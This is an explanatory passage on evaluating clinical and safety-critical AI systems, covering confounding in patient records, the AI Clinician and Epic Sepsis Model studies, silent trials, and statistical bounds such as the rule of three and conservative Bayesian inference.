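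The method also works only if doctors sometimes took the actions that the new policy recommends. If the policy recommends treating mild patients and doctors never did, the records contain no treated mild patients to weight. Repeated decisions make this problem worse, because a patient's weight is the product of the weights at each step. Suppose doctors choose between two doses equally often and a new policy always specifies one of them. Only about one patient in 1,024 would receive the recommended dose at all ten of ten decisions, so records of 100,000 patients would yield about 98 usable cases.

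### The AI Clinician

In a well-known attempt to learn sepsis treatment from patient records, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built a system to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). Its training set covered about 100,000 intensive-care patients and every decision their doctors made, according to Imperial College London's announcement (Wighton, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*).

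Komorowski and colleagues modelled care as a Markov decision process, which is simpler than the framework in the first section because it assumes that the decision-maker knows the state. They therefore treated the recorded measurements as though they were the patient's whole condition. They first calculated the average return of each treatment that doctors had given, measured by 90-day survival on a scale from −100 to +100. An algorithm then found the treatments with the highest expected return.

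Komorowski and colleagues reported that the system's choices had a reliably higher value on average than the doctors'. In a separate group of patients, they found that mortality was lowest among those whose actual doses matched the system's recommendations.

The severity table shows why the matching result is weaker evidence than it appears. Patients whose care matched a policy of treating nobody died at a rate of 16%, compared with 25% for the other patients. The policy passes the test, but adopting it would raise deaths from 410 to 500. Doctors' doses can likewise match a recommendation more often in patients who were already more likely to survive.

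Critics responded soon after publication. Jeter and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, argued that large datasets and complex methods had let many researchers in the field work with "relatively little oversight". Komorowski and colleagues then published a more detailed account of their work, *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. More detail could clarify the calculations, but using the same records to establish that the system would save lives would still require an assumption about what the records left out, which a randomised comparison would not need.

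### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

*Sensitivity analysis* makes the assumption about missing information explicit by calculating how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to influence treatment to change the conclusion.

In the severity example, the records suggest that the drug is harmful. Suppose instead that it has no effect. The same 410 patients would then have died with or without it. Doctors treated 250 of them and not the other 160, so their odds of treatment were about 1.56 to 1, compared with 1 to 1 for all patients. If doctors could recognise the patients who were going to die, and this raised those patients' odds of treatment by a factor of 1.56, that alone would explain the apparent harm. Severity predicts death less perfectly, but it influenced treatment more strongly. The odds of treatment were 4 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 4 for mild ones, which was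 enough to make a helpful drug look harmful.

A widely used version of this method, the *marginal sensitivity model*, sets a limit on how much a hidden factor can multiply or divide the odds of treatment. The analyst then calculates the lowest and highest death rates that fit the records:

| Assumed limit | Death rate if all patients get the drug | Death rate if none do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounder) | 25.0% | 16.0% |
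| 1.2 | 22.9% to 27.5% | 14.7% to 17.6% |
| 1.56 | 20.5% to 32.0% | 13.1% to 20.5% |
| 4 | 15.6% to 53.1% | 10.0% to 40.0% |

In the example, severity's real influence is 4, and the ranges for a limit of 4 contain the true rates, 17.5% and 25%. The ranges would be wider if they included ordinary sampling error.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises practitioners to trust an estimate when its range is narrow, and to collect more data on the missing factors when it is wide. How well this works depends on the assumed limit. An analyst who set the limit at 1.2 would get two narrow ranges that do not overlap, and would wrongly conclude that the drug kills people. The analyst cannot work out the right limit from the records, because they do not contain the hidden factor.

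Researchers disagree about whether the limit needs a practical interpretation. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026), some think it is enough that the original model might be false for some reason, while others, including the economist James Heckman, want the analysis to rest on an interpretable model. The paper represents the hidden factor as a set of distinct groups, much like the severe and mild patients here. Hospitals have good reason to prefer this approach, because a doctor can judge whether unrecorded severity might quadruple the odds of treatment but may have no opinion about an abstract parameter.

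Long courses of treatment are harder to evaluate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes applications to sepsis care and to a trial for autistic children, using a related measure of the strength of a hidden confounder. Comparisons between policies held up at strengths above five when the confounder could affect only one decision, but the bounds stopped being informative at about 1.5 when it could affect every decision. Small distortions can compound over many decisions. For example, a factor of 1.5 at each of ten decisions multiplies to about 58.

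Some recent work uses such bounds to choose a policy. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a cautious approach in which an AI system acts only if the lower bound on the benefit exceeds a threshold. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) develops methods for selecting the policy with the best worst-case result or the best worst-case improvement.

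These two criteria can lead to different decisions. With a limit of 4, the worst case is 53.1% mortality for treating everyone and 40% for treating nobody. A hospital that compared only those two figures would withhold the drug, even though treating everyone is better. If it instead required a guaranteed improvement on its present death rate of 20.5%, it would reject both policies and keep its current practice. The bounds would have prevented the 90 extra deaths, but they could not have shown the hospital that the drug works.

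### The Epic Sepsis Model

A model that only predicts illness avoids the problem of evaluating an untried treatment, but doctors' past decisions can still inflate its score. The Epic Sepsis Model, the commercial alert mentioned in the first section, is the best-documented case. Epic supplies electronic health records and had 42% of the US acute-care market in 2024, according to TechTarget. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

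In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. They found an AUC of 0.63. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that they called this "substantially worse" than Epic's own figure. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. The alerts identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or 7% of sepsis cases.

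Epic objected that the researchers had tested a hypothetical setup, without the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It said a higher threshold would reduce false alarms for doctors and nurses, and that the model would probably have identified those 183 patients in real use. But raising the threshold would also have made the model miss more cases. The choice of threshold cannot explain the low AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds.

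The two sides had also measured different things. Tech Brew (2021) reports that Epic trained the model to flag when doctors would submit bills for sepsis treatment, which may not be when a patient first shows symptoms. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said the model was "trying to predict what physicians are already doing". In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but argued that defining sepsis by billing codes was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

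Michigan researchers tested this suspicion directly in a later study. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 hospital stays and changed only which of the model's predictions they counted:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
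| Only those that also came before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

The signs that clinicians suspected sepsis were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a test for lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood of very ill patients. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already begun treatment.

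Early predictions are also harder because less information is available. To account for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, so part of the Epic model's decline probably came from the harder task. But the Epic model's AUC fell further, to no better than chance. The study covered one medical centre, and other definitions of sepsis might have given different figures.

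An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had reported benefits, including 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner. A model that ranks patients poorly could still help, for instance by prompting staff to check patients more often. But the claimed benefits depend on how those organisations chose their comparison patients.

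In 2022 Epic released a substantially revised model that hospitals can train on their own patients and that addresses earlier criticisms of the original's methods. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same visits. The new model's AUC was only slightly lower, between 0.80 and 0.90, when counting only predictions made before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

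The revised model still produced many false alarms. When each health system set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 to 37, so one copied from another hospital could be badly wrong. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the revised model and more than 100 still used the original, according to Epic's figures in the study.

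A model's measured performance also depends on how researchers count predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many evaluations use a single value for each patient, such as their highest score. But a nurse receives a stream of scores and must decide whether the latest one matters. Wong and colleagues evaluated every prediction separately and found that hospitals had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours.

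In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues evaluated the revised model on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals, without showing clinicians its scores. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. The AUC of 0.89, under the Sepsis-3 definition, did not change when they excluded predictions made after an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they excluded those made after the first lactate order. Kamran and colleagues had found that a lactate order was the first sign of suspicion in 47% of sepsis cases, so some of the revised model's accuracy may still come from doctors' own suspicions.

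Both 2026 evaluations used definitions of sepsis that depend on treatment. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a case that doctors missed completely would count as a patient without sepsis. The recorded start of the illness can also be too late to be useful. In the survey *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert three hours before that point would still come four hours after the clinicians, on average, would have started antibiotics.

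### What simulators add

Simulators let developers test actions that nobody has taken. Developers can run the same simulated patient with and without a drug, or create thousands of rare emergencies. They also know the simulated patient's hidden state, so they can check whether an estimation method recovers it. The severity table works the same way on a small scale. Its true death rates are given, so readers can see that weighting produces the correct answer only when the records include severity.

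Whether a simulator's results hold for real patients depends on its assumptions about cause and effect. Suppose a developer builds one from the hospital's records but leaves out severity, so that 25% of simulated patients die with the drug and 16% without it. The simulator predicts that withholding the drug from everyone would reduce the death rate from 20.5% to 16%, when the rate would actually rise to 25%. The developer might still take the simulator to be accurate, because when half the simulated patients are treated, as at the real hospital, their overall death rate is 20.5%, exactly as in the records.

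Developers therefore need to check how the simulator responds to changes, as well as whether it reproduces the past. If a randomised trial has tested the drug, the simulator should reproduce the trial's result. Grid planners can likewise test their models of solar, wind and battery plants against recordings of real faults.

The simulated measurements need checking as well. Many simulators supply complete readings at regular intervals, but doctors order tests when they are worried, and equipment may fail during emergencies, when the readings matter most. Assumptions about staff are often harder to verify. A simulated nurse may respond to every alert within minutes, while a real one may be busy or may have stopped trusting the system after a run of false alarms. Developers without good evidence on response times can repeat the simulation with slower and less reliable responses to find the point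 at which the alert no longer helps patients.

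## Running the system live without letting it act

The next step after testing on stored records is a *silent trial*, in which the AI system runs on live cases but staff do not see its outputs. Engineers usually call this shadow mode.

Live data can differ from stored records even when both come from the same hospital. Suppose a nurse draws a patient's blood at 8:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 10:00. If the records list the result under 8:00, the alert can use it for a 9:00 prediction when tested on those records, but on the ward the result would not be available until 10:00.

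Developers may also exclude patients for reasons that nobody could know when the prediction is made. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes CHARTwatch, a warning system for deteriorating patients at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. The developers left stays shorter than eight hours out of the training data. A live system cannot exclude those stays, because nobody knows on admission how long a patient will stay, so the developers kept them in the data from the silent run.

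### The steps of a silent trial

The hospital first connects the system to its live data and checks that every input arrives in time and in the right units. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes software that Stanford built to run researchers' models inside its electronic medical records. The researchers had trained their models on a data warehouse, a copy of the records that had been processed several times. Live predictions had to use the working database, so engineers matched each input in the warehouse to its counterpart in that database.

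At St. Michael's, the silent run exposed unreliable database connections, and the team stopped using medication records and nurses' notes as inputs. The model performed just as well without them. During the run, the hospital also switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage, so the team had to rescale the new results before the model could use them.

Once the connection works, the system runs on its normal schedule and the software stores each output with the time, the patient's identity and the inputs. In Stanford's design, a second program later adds the outcome, such as whether the patient was readmitted within 30 days. The time stamp shows that the prediction came before the outcome, and the stored inputs let developers run a repaired model on the same data the original received.

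The staff who treat the patients must not see the outputs, or their response could make a correct warning look like a false alarm. As in the audits described earlier, the people who judge the outcomes should not see the outputs either, and they need to review a random sample that includes patients the system did not flag.

The hospital then compares the results with criteria it wrote down before the trial. It might require the sepsis alert to catch at least 80% of cases and to send each nurse no more than two messages per shift. These criteria determine how long the trial must run. If the alert catches 42 of 50 patients with sepsis, or 84%, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%. If it catches 84% of 400 patients, the range narrows to between 80% and 87%, so even the low end just meets the requirement. At the Michigan hospital that tested the Epic Sepsis Model, 7% of stays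 involved sepsis, so a similar hospital would need about 5,700 stays to find 400 cases.

Without a limit set in advance, people can interpret the same result differently. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts whether children with heart disease will stay in hospital for up to three days or for longer. The model was right 88% of the time on test records and 78% of the time in a silent run at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital, which covered 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024. Rigny and colleagues call the live results consistent with the earlier ones, but the error rate had nearly doubled, from 12% to 22%. A manager who planned to use the predictions to allocate beds might not have accepted that increase.

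The doctors at St. Michael's said beforehand that they wanted no more than about two false alerts for each correct one. The developers chose a threshold at which 40% of flagged patients in their validation records went on to deteriorate. In the silent run the share was 31%, or about 2.3 false alerts for each correct one, slightly over the doctors' limit. The hospital went ahead, starting with two of its seven medical teams. In the first 19 months of real use the share was 27%, although some flagged patients may have avoided deterioration because staff responded to the alert.

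If the system fails, developers look for the cause, repair the system and run another silent trial on new patients, because testing the repair on the patients it was fitted to would overstate how well it works.

### The Toronto hydronephrosis trial

Hydronephrosis is a swelling of one or both kidneys caused by poor urine drainage. In some infants it goes away by itself, but others have an obstruction and need surgery. Doctors usually scan these infants with ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and some children also have tests that involve radiation and a urinary catheter. Researchers at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children built a model to predict from ultrasound images which kidneys would need surgery, partly to reduce invasive testing. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened when they ran it on new patients.

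They measured its accuracy with the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the same measure as the AUC in the previous section. To draw the curve, researchers move the alert threshold from strictest to loosest. At each setting, they plot the share of obstructed kidneys the model flags against the share of unobstructed kidneys it wrongly flags. The area under the curve equals the ranking probability given earlier, so guessing scores 0.5.

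The original data contained 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children. The researchers held back a random fifth of the data for testing, and the model's AUROC on it was 0.90. They chose a threshold meant to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys because the clinicians considered missed cases especially harmful.

From August to December 2020, doctors treated new patients as usual while a separate research team recorded the model's predictions. On 523 new scans, the AUROC was 0.50. The model flagged every scan as obstructed, although about three in four were not.

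The researchers first suspected that the patients had changed. The new children were younger, averaging 35 weeks old compared with 61, and the share of obstructed kidneys on the right side had risen from 36% to 42%. The researchers therefore added each child's age and the side of the kidney to the model's inputs, but the AUROC rose only to 0.51. Setting all the ages to zero brought it to 0.57, and doing the same for the side brought it to 0.54. In both cases, the model still flagged almost every scan.

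The researchers then looked at the image files. The original scans were processed JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs, some of them unprocessed. JPEG compression discards some detail that PNG compression keeps, so two files of the same scan can contain different pixel values. Putting the new scans through the original processing steps did not solve the problem. The model's performance recovered only when the researchers also saved the processed scans as JPEGs and reloaded them. Its AUROC on the same 523 scans rose to 0.85, or to 0.84 without the age and side inputs.

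The researchers then retrained the model on both sets of scans and ran it silently on 711 new ones:

| Test | AUROC | Obstructed kidneys flagged | Unobstructed kidneys not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original records, held-back fifth | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same scans, with age and side added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Same scans, with image files also corrected | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
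| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

The last row is the fairest estimate of how the final model would perform, because the researchers had not used those scans to find the fault. The model ranked kidneys as well as it had on the original records, but the threshold was now too low. As a result, the model caught more than the 90% of obstructed kidneys the clinicians had asked for, but it also raised more false alarms. The percentages in the table imply that it flagged about 366 of the 711 scans, of which only about 73 showed obstructed kidneys. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the researchers would have had to test it on another set of patients.

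The trial had some weaknesses. The 711 scans came from 202 children, and scans of the same child tend to be alike, so they provide less information than scans of 711 children would. Kwong and colleagues also counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery. They acknowledge that the decision to operate depends on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes, and a silent trial cannot show whether the surgery was necessary.

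The researchers also used the trial period to learn how the tool might fit into the clinic. Getting a prediction took less than a minute on average, even without training. Of the 44 families who answered a questionnaire, 68% supported using AI in their child's care. Some of the others feared it would replace their contact with the doctor.

### Results and practice at other hospitals

Stanford's 12 models showed smaller declines. Each predicted whether one blood measurement, such as sodium or haemoglobin, would be abnormal, and the hospital hoped to use the predictions to avoid unnecessary tests. The models ran silently from January 11 to February 15, 2023, whenever a doctor ordered one of the tests. All 12 had a lower AUROC live than on past records, with falls ranging from 0.01 for calcium to 0.08 for sodium. Seven fell by 0.05 or more.

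Corbin and colleagues suggest three possible causes: patients or practice had changed, some inputs in the warehouse were not yet available when the prediction was made, and engineers had matched some inputs imperfectly. The models did better on patients with more inputs available, which fits the two explanations involving inputs. Corbin and colleagues recommend basing the final decision to deploy on live results where possible. Cloud computing for their trial cost less than $300, but the staff needed to connect and maintain such a system cost far more.

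Few published studies reach this stage. The editorial *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* notes that most articles in the collection it introduces did not reach shadow testing or prospective trials. For *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, researchers led by a team at Adelaide University searched three databases for silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Of the 891 articles they found, 75 met their criteria.

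Those 75 studies differed widely in what they called a silent trial, why they ran one and what they reported. Most gave technical measures such as AUROC and the share of correct alerts. Far fewer described checking the outputs against patients' true conditions at the hospital, and those checks varied greatly in thoroughness. This is a serious omission, because a score is unreliable if the outcomes used to calculate it are wrong. The review also found relatively little discussion of how people would use the systems.

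Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that no formal guidelines for silent trials exist. Melissa McCradden, who co-wrote the review, leads the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), an international project to write them. She wants silent trials to become mandatory when adopting AI tools in medicine.

McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, introduce the project and argue that hospitals use silent trials too narrowly. They suggest using these trials to choose risk thresholds, check data security and workflow, compare performance across groups of local patients, and involve patients in planning. The Toronto researchers did several of these things, including checking the final model's accuracy by sex, postal code and ultrasound machine. The model caught at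 least 95% of obstructed kidneys in every group that had any, but it left only 48% of unobstructed kidneys unflagged among children with swelling on the left side, compared with 60% for the right.

### From silent scores to prevented harm

A silent system changes nothing on the ward, so the trial yields no data on what happens when staff act on its outputs. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, explain how an accurate model can still bring little benefit.

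Suppose the sepsis alert runs silently and correctly flags 40 patients who go on to deteriorate. If staff had received those alerts, they could have prevented at most 40 of these cases. If the response to an alert multiplies every flagged patient's risk by the same factor ρ, the expected number prevented is

(1 − ρ) × 40.

The alert prevents 10 cases if ρ is 0.75 but none if ρ is 1, which might happen because the nurses had already noticed those patients. If the response does harm, for example through side effects of unnecessary drugs, ρ exceeds 1. The silent trial cannot provide an estimate of ρ because nobody responded to an alert.

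If the response to an alert helps some patients more than others, scores from a silent run may not even show which of two alerts is better. Suppose 100 patients deteriorate. Earlier treatment would save 50 of them, and the other 50 are already too ill for it to help. One alert catches 40 of the treatable patients and 10 of the rest, while another catches 10 and 40. Both catch half of the patients who deteriorate, but acting on the first could save 40 people and acting on the second only 10.

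Hourly alerts create a further difficulty, because a doctor may change the treatment after the first real alert, which changes the patient's later readings and therefore the later alerts. Schuler and colleagues compared two ways of counting alerts, using hospital records from an existing warning system with hourly risk scores. At a threshold of 1% risk, the system would have produced about 3.6 million alerts if they counted every hour above the threshold, but about 248,000 if they counted only each patient's first alert. They recommend counting first alerts, because everything recorded before the first alert would have been the same with the system switched on. The number of first alerts followed by a bad outcome then gives an estimated upper limit on the harm the system could prevent.

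They also tested their argument in a simulation. Each simulated patient was a point drifting along a line, and crossing a boundary counted as a bad outcome. An alert triggered a push in the other direction, which could come too late if the point was already moving fast. They compared the ceiling from silent alerts with the results of a simulated randomised trial that had 1,000 patients in each group:

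| Risk threshold | Silent first alerts | Followed by a bad outcome | Bad outcomes prevented by real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 908 | 702 | 606 |
| 0.4 | 435 | 348 | 74 |
| 0.6 | 136 | 98 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 13 | 27 |

Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the share of silent alerts that were correct from 77% to 80%. But real alerts prevented only about an eighth as many bad outcomes at 0.4, because they usually came too late. A hospital worried about false alarms might have chosen the higher threshold if it had seen only the silent results. In the last row, the estimated number prevented exceeds the estimated ceiling because both are subject to chance.

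A hospital can use time stamps to check whether staff had ordered antibiotics or called a doctor before each correct silent alert. An alert is less likely to help patients whom staff were already treating. The hospital can count the remaining alerts to estimate how many patients the alerts might help, but it cannot tell from this count how many would benefit.

Researchers have to let people use the system to find out. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, did this in a separate study after their silent trial. Their system uses language models to find the side effects of certain cancer drugs in doctors' notes. They measured accuracy with F₁, which has a maximum of 1 and falls when a system misses real events or reports false ones. On past notes, the system scored 0.92 for detecting current side effects.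 When it ran silently on 884 new notes in 2025, it scored 0.72 for detecting and describing current side effects and 0.79 for past ones.

They then asked 17 research staff to review notes both with and without the system, in random order. The median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds, and staff agreed with each other much more often. The silent trial could not have shown either effect. The second study measured how well staff reviewed notes, so finding out whether patients fared better would require another comparison.

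### Vehicles and industrial controllers

Developers of self-driving cars can run new software in shadow mode while a person drives. The software receives the live camera images and calculates how it would steer and brake, and engineers study the moments when this differs from what the driver does. But the recording stops being a fair test soon after the first difference. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and the software would brake at 4 metres per second squared while the driver keeps a constant speed. Two seconds later, the braking car would be 8 metres further back and moving at only 12 metres per second. Every later image shows the road from a position the braking car would not yet have reached, and the recording cannot show whether the car behind would have stopped in time. Engineers can still compare the software's next action with the driver's at each moment, but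 they need a simulator with realistic assumptions about other drivers to see where a series of the software's actions would lead.

Industrial controllers raise the same problem, and the silent run itself can make some of them malfunction. Many controllers add up past errors and respond more strongly the longer an error lasts. Suppose the working controller on a water tank keeps the level 2 centimetres below the target while a new controller runs in shadow mode. The new controller commands the inlet valve to open further, but the command has no effect, so the error remains. As its total of past errors grows, it commands an ever wider opening. If engineers then switched it on, it might open the valve fully and flood the tank. To prevent this, they keep its output matched to the working controller's until they hand over control, but this means the shadow run cannot show how the new controller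 would have managed the tank alone.

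## How much safety a small first stage can prove

A silent trial cannot show what happens when people act on an AI system's outputs, so a hospital eventually has to switch the system on for some patients. Suppose it lets the sepsis alert send messages on two wards, and the first 300 patients pass through without a failure, meaning a serious harm that investigators can trace to the alert. One example would be a message that sends a doctor to the wrong bed while another patient collapses. A slight rise in the death rate would not count, because investigators could not trace any single death to the alert. Detecting such a rise requires a comparison group. The clean record is encouraging, but an alert that causes an average of one failure per 200 patients would still have about a 22% chance of causing none in 300.

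### The rule of three

If a system fails in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, it gets through n cases without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is approximately −p when p is small. The resulting bound, 3/n, is called the *rule of three*. After 300 cases without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%, so lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many cases. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the hospital would need about 475 patients to reach 1%.

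The 95% confidence in this bound describes the test rather than the system, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). If the true failure rate were above 1%, at most 5% of such trials would have no failures. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%. Nobody can calculate that probability without first stating how likely various failure rates were before the trial.

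The rule also requires independent cases. Suppose the alert misreads data from one old type of bedside monitor, and 300 patients come from ten wards that each use a single type. For detecting this fault, the hospital has ten independent observations rather than 300, and up to a quarter of its wards could use the old monitor without the trial revealing the problem. A first stage on two wards would provide almost no evidence about the fault. Similarly, a trial in July includes no winter influenza, however many patients it covers.

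### Failures that nobody notices

The hospital can count only the failures it finds. If its monitoring catches a share s of them, and chance alone decides which, it records failures at a rate of s × p. Putting this in place of p gives

p ≈ 3/(s × n).

In the audit described earlier, a computer rule flagged 13 of the 25 failures that specialists found, so s was about 0.52. A hospital that relied on the rule would get a bound of 1.9%, instead of 1%, from 300 patients without a flagged failure. The audit was small, and its result is compatible with a true share as low as a third, which would raise the bound to 3%.

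s has to apply to the failures that the new system causes, so specialists need to repeat the audit during the stage. If monitoring catches almost none of the new failures, s is close to zero and the clean record places no useful limit on how often they occur. Some harm also takes time to appear. If the hospital cares about deaths within 90 days, a patient who went home last week should not be counted in n yet.

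### Driverless cars and 275 million miles

In a 2016 RAND study, *Driving to Safety*, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover it (Strigini, 2021). Showing a 20% improvement on human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, and a fleet that achieved the improvement could expect about 43 deaths over that distance.

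Aviation regulators set an even harder target: catastrophic failures must be rarer than one in a billion flight hours (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*). By the rule of three, a test would need 3 billion hours without such a failure to show this. Western aviation regulators therefore ask software developers for evidence that they followed thorough design and checking practices, rather than statistical proof. Britain's nuclear regulator wants both evidence of careful production and independent checks, including statistical testing.

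By 2020 Waymo, the driverless-car company, had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously, according to Zhao and colleagues. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the bound on the death rate would have been 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. Mileage has grown since 2020, but even 100 million miles without a death would give a bound of 3 per 100 million, almost three times the human rate.

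Injury crashes happen much more often than deaths, so a fleet can learn about them sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers have one injury crash per million miles on the same streets, and that a driverless fleet has 8 in 20 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 20. Allowing for chance, the fleet's long-run rate is between 17% and 79% of the human rate, which is good evidence of fewer injuries. Human drivers would cause only about 0.2 deaths over the same distance, so the operator can learn very little from the fleet's record on deaths. The operator also can't assume that deaths fall as much as injuries, because a car that handles ordinary traffic gently may still fail in the rare situations that kill people.

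Such comparisons also depend on the figure used for human drivers. A national death rate averages over good and bad drivers and over roads that the fleet may never use. A company will have a better record if it keeps its cars off difficult roads or out of bad weather. Human drivers do not report every minor collision, whereas a driverless car's sensors may record each one, which biases the comparison against the driverless cars. The company may also have changed the software several times while the miles accumulated.

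Developers sometimes count how often a safety driver takes over, because takeovers are more frequent than crashes. Zhao and colleagues think the trend in takeovers is useful for planning but should not be the basis for safety decisions. Takeovers can become rarer because the software has improved or because the drivers have come to trust it.

### Forecasting the next stage

A manager deciding whether to expand needs to know how likely the next stage is to be free of failures, and the rule of three predicts this poorly. After T cases without a failure, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/T on the failure rate. At that rate, the next T cases would bring three failures on average, and would bring none only 5% of the time. A manager who planned for the bound would never expand, although engineers usually have good reasons from design reviews and earlier tests to expect a lower failure rate.

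Bayesian statistics can include those reasons. Before the trial, an assessor assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, called a *prior*, and then updates them with the results. A complete prior is difficult to give because it needs a probability for every possible rate. Some analysts treat all rates as equally likely because the arithmetic is easy. After T clean cases, this prior gives a 50% chance that T more will be clean. But it also assumes, before the trial, a 90% chance that the system fails in more than one case in ten, and no hospital would switch on an alert if it believed that.

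*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced *conservative Bayesian inference*. Assessors state only the part of the prior that they can defend. Of the complete priors consistent with that part, the calculation uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

Suppose an assessor can defend a 90% probability that the system has no fault able to cause a failure, and cannot say how often a faulty system would fail. Let x be the probability that a faulty system gets through the first T cases cleanly. It gets through T more with probability x again. Given a clean first stage, the chance of a clean second one is therefore

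(0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x),

where the bottom line is the probability that the first stage is clean and the top line the probability that both are. If x is 0, any faulty system would have failed already, so the forecast is 100%. If x is 1, the fault is too mild ever to matter, and the forecast is again 100%. The lowest value lies between them, at x ≈ 0.487, and is 97.4%. Spreading the 10% over several failure rates cannot give a lower figure, because the forecast is at least 97.4% for each of them.

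For a next stage k times as long as the first, x² becomes x to the power k + 1. With ten times the exposure, the lowest value is 92.7%. The same calculation with other priors gives the following minimum chances of a clean next stage:

| Next stage, compared with exposure so far | 50% prior probability of no fault | 90% prior | 99% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 82.8% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| 2 times | 75.0% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
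| 5 times | 65.2% | 94.0% | 99.4% |
| 10 times | 59.6% | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| 100 times | 51.6% | 90.5% | 99.1% |

The figures depend on the ratio between the stages, not their length, so they apply equally to 300 patients and 300,000 miles. An operator who doubles the total exposure at every stage can use the top row each time.

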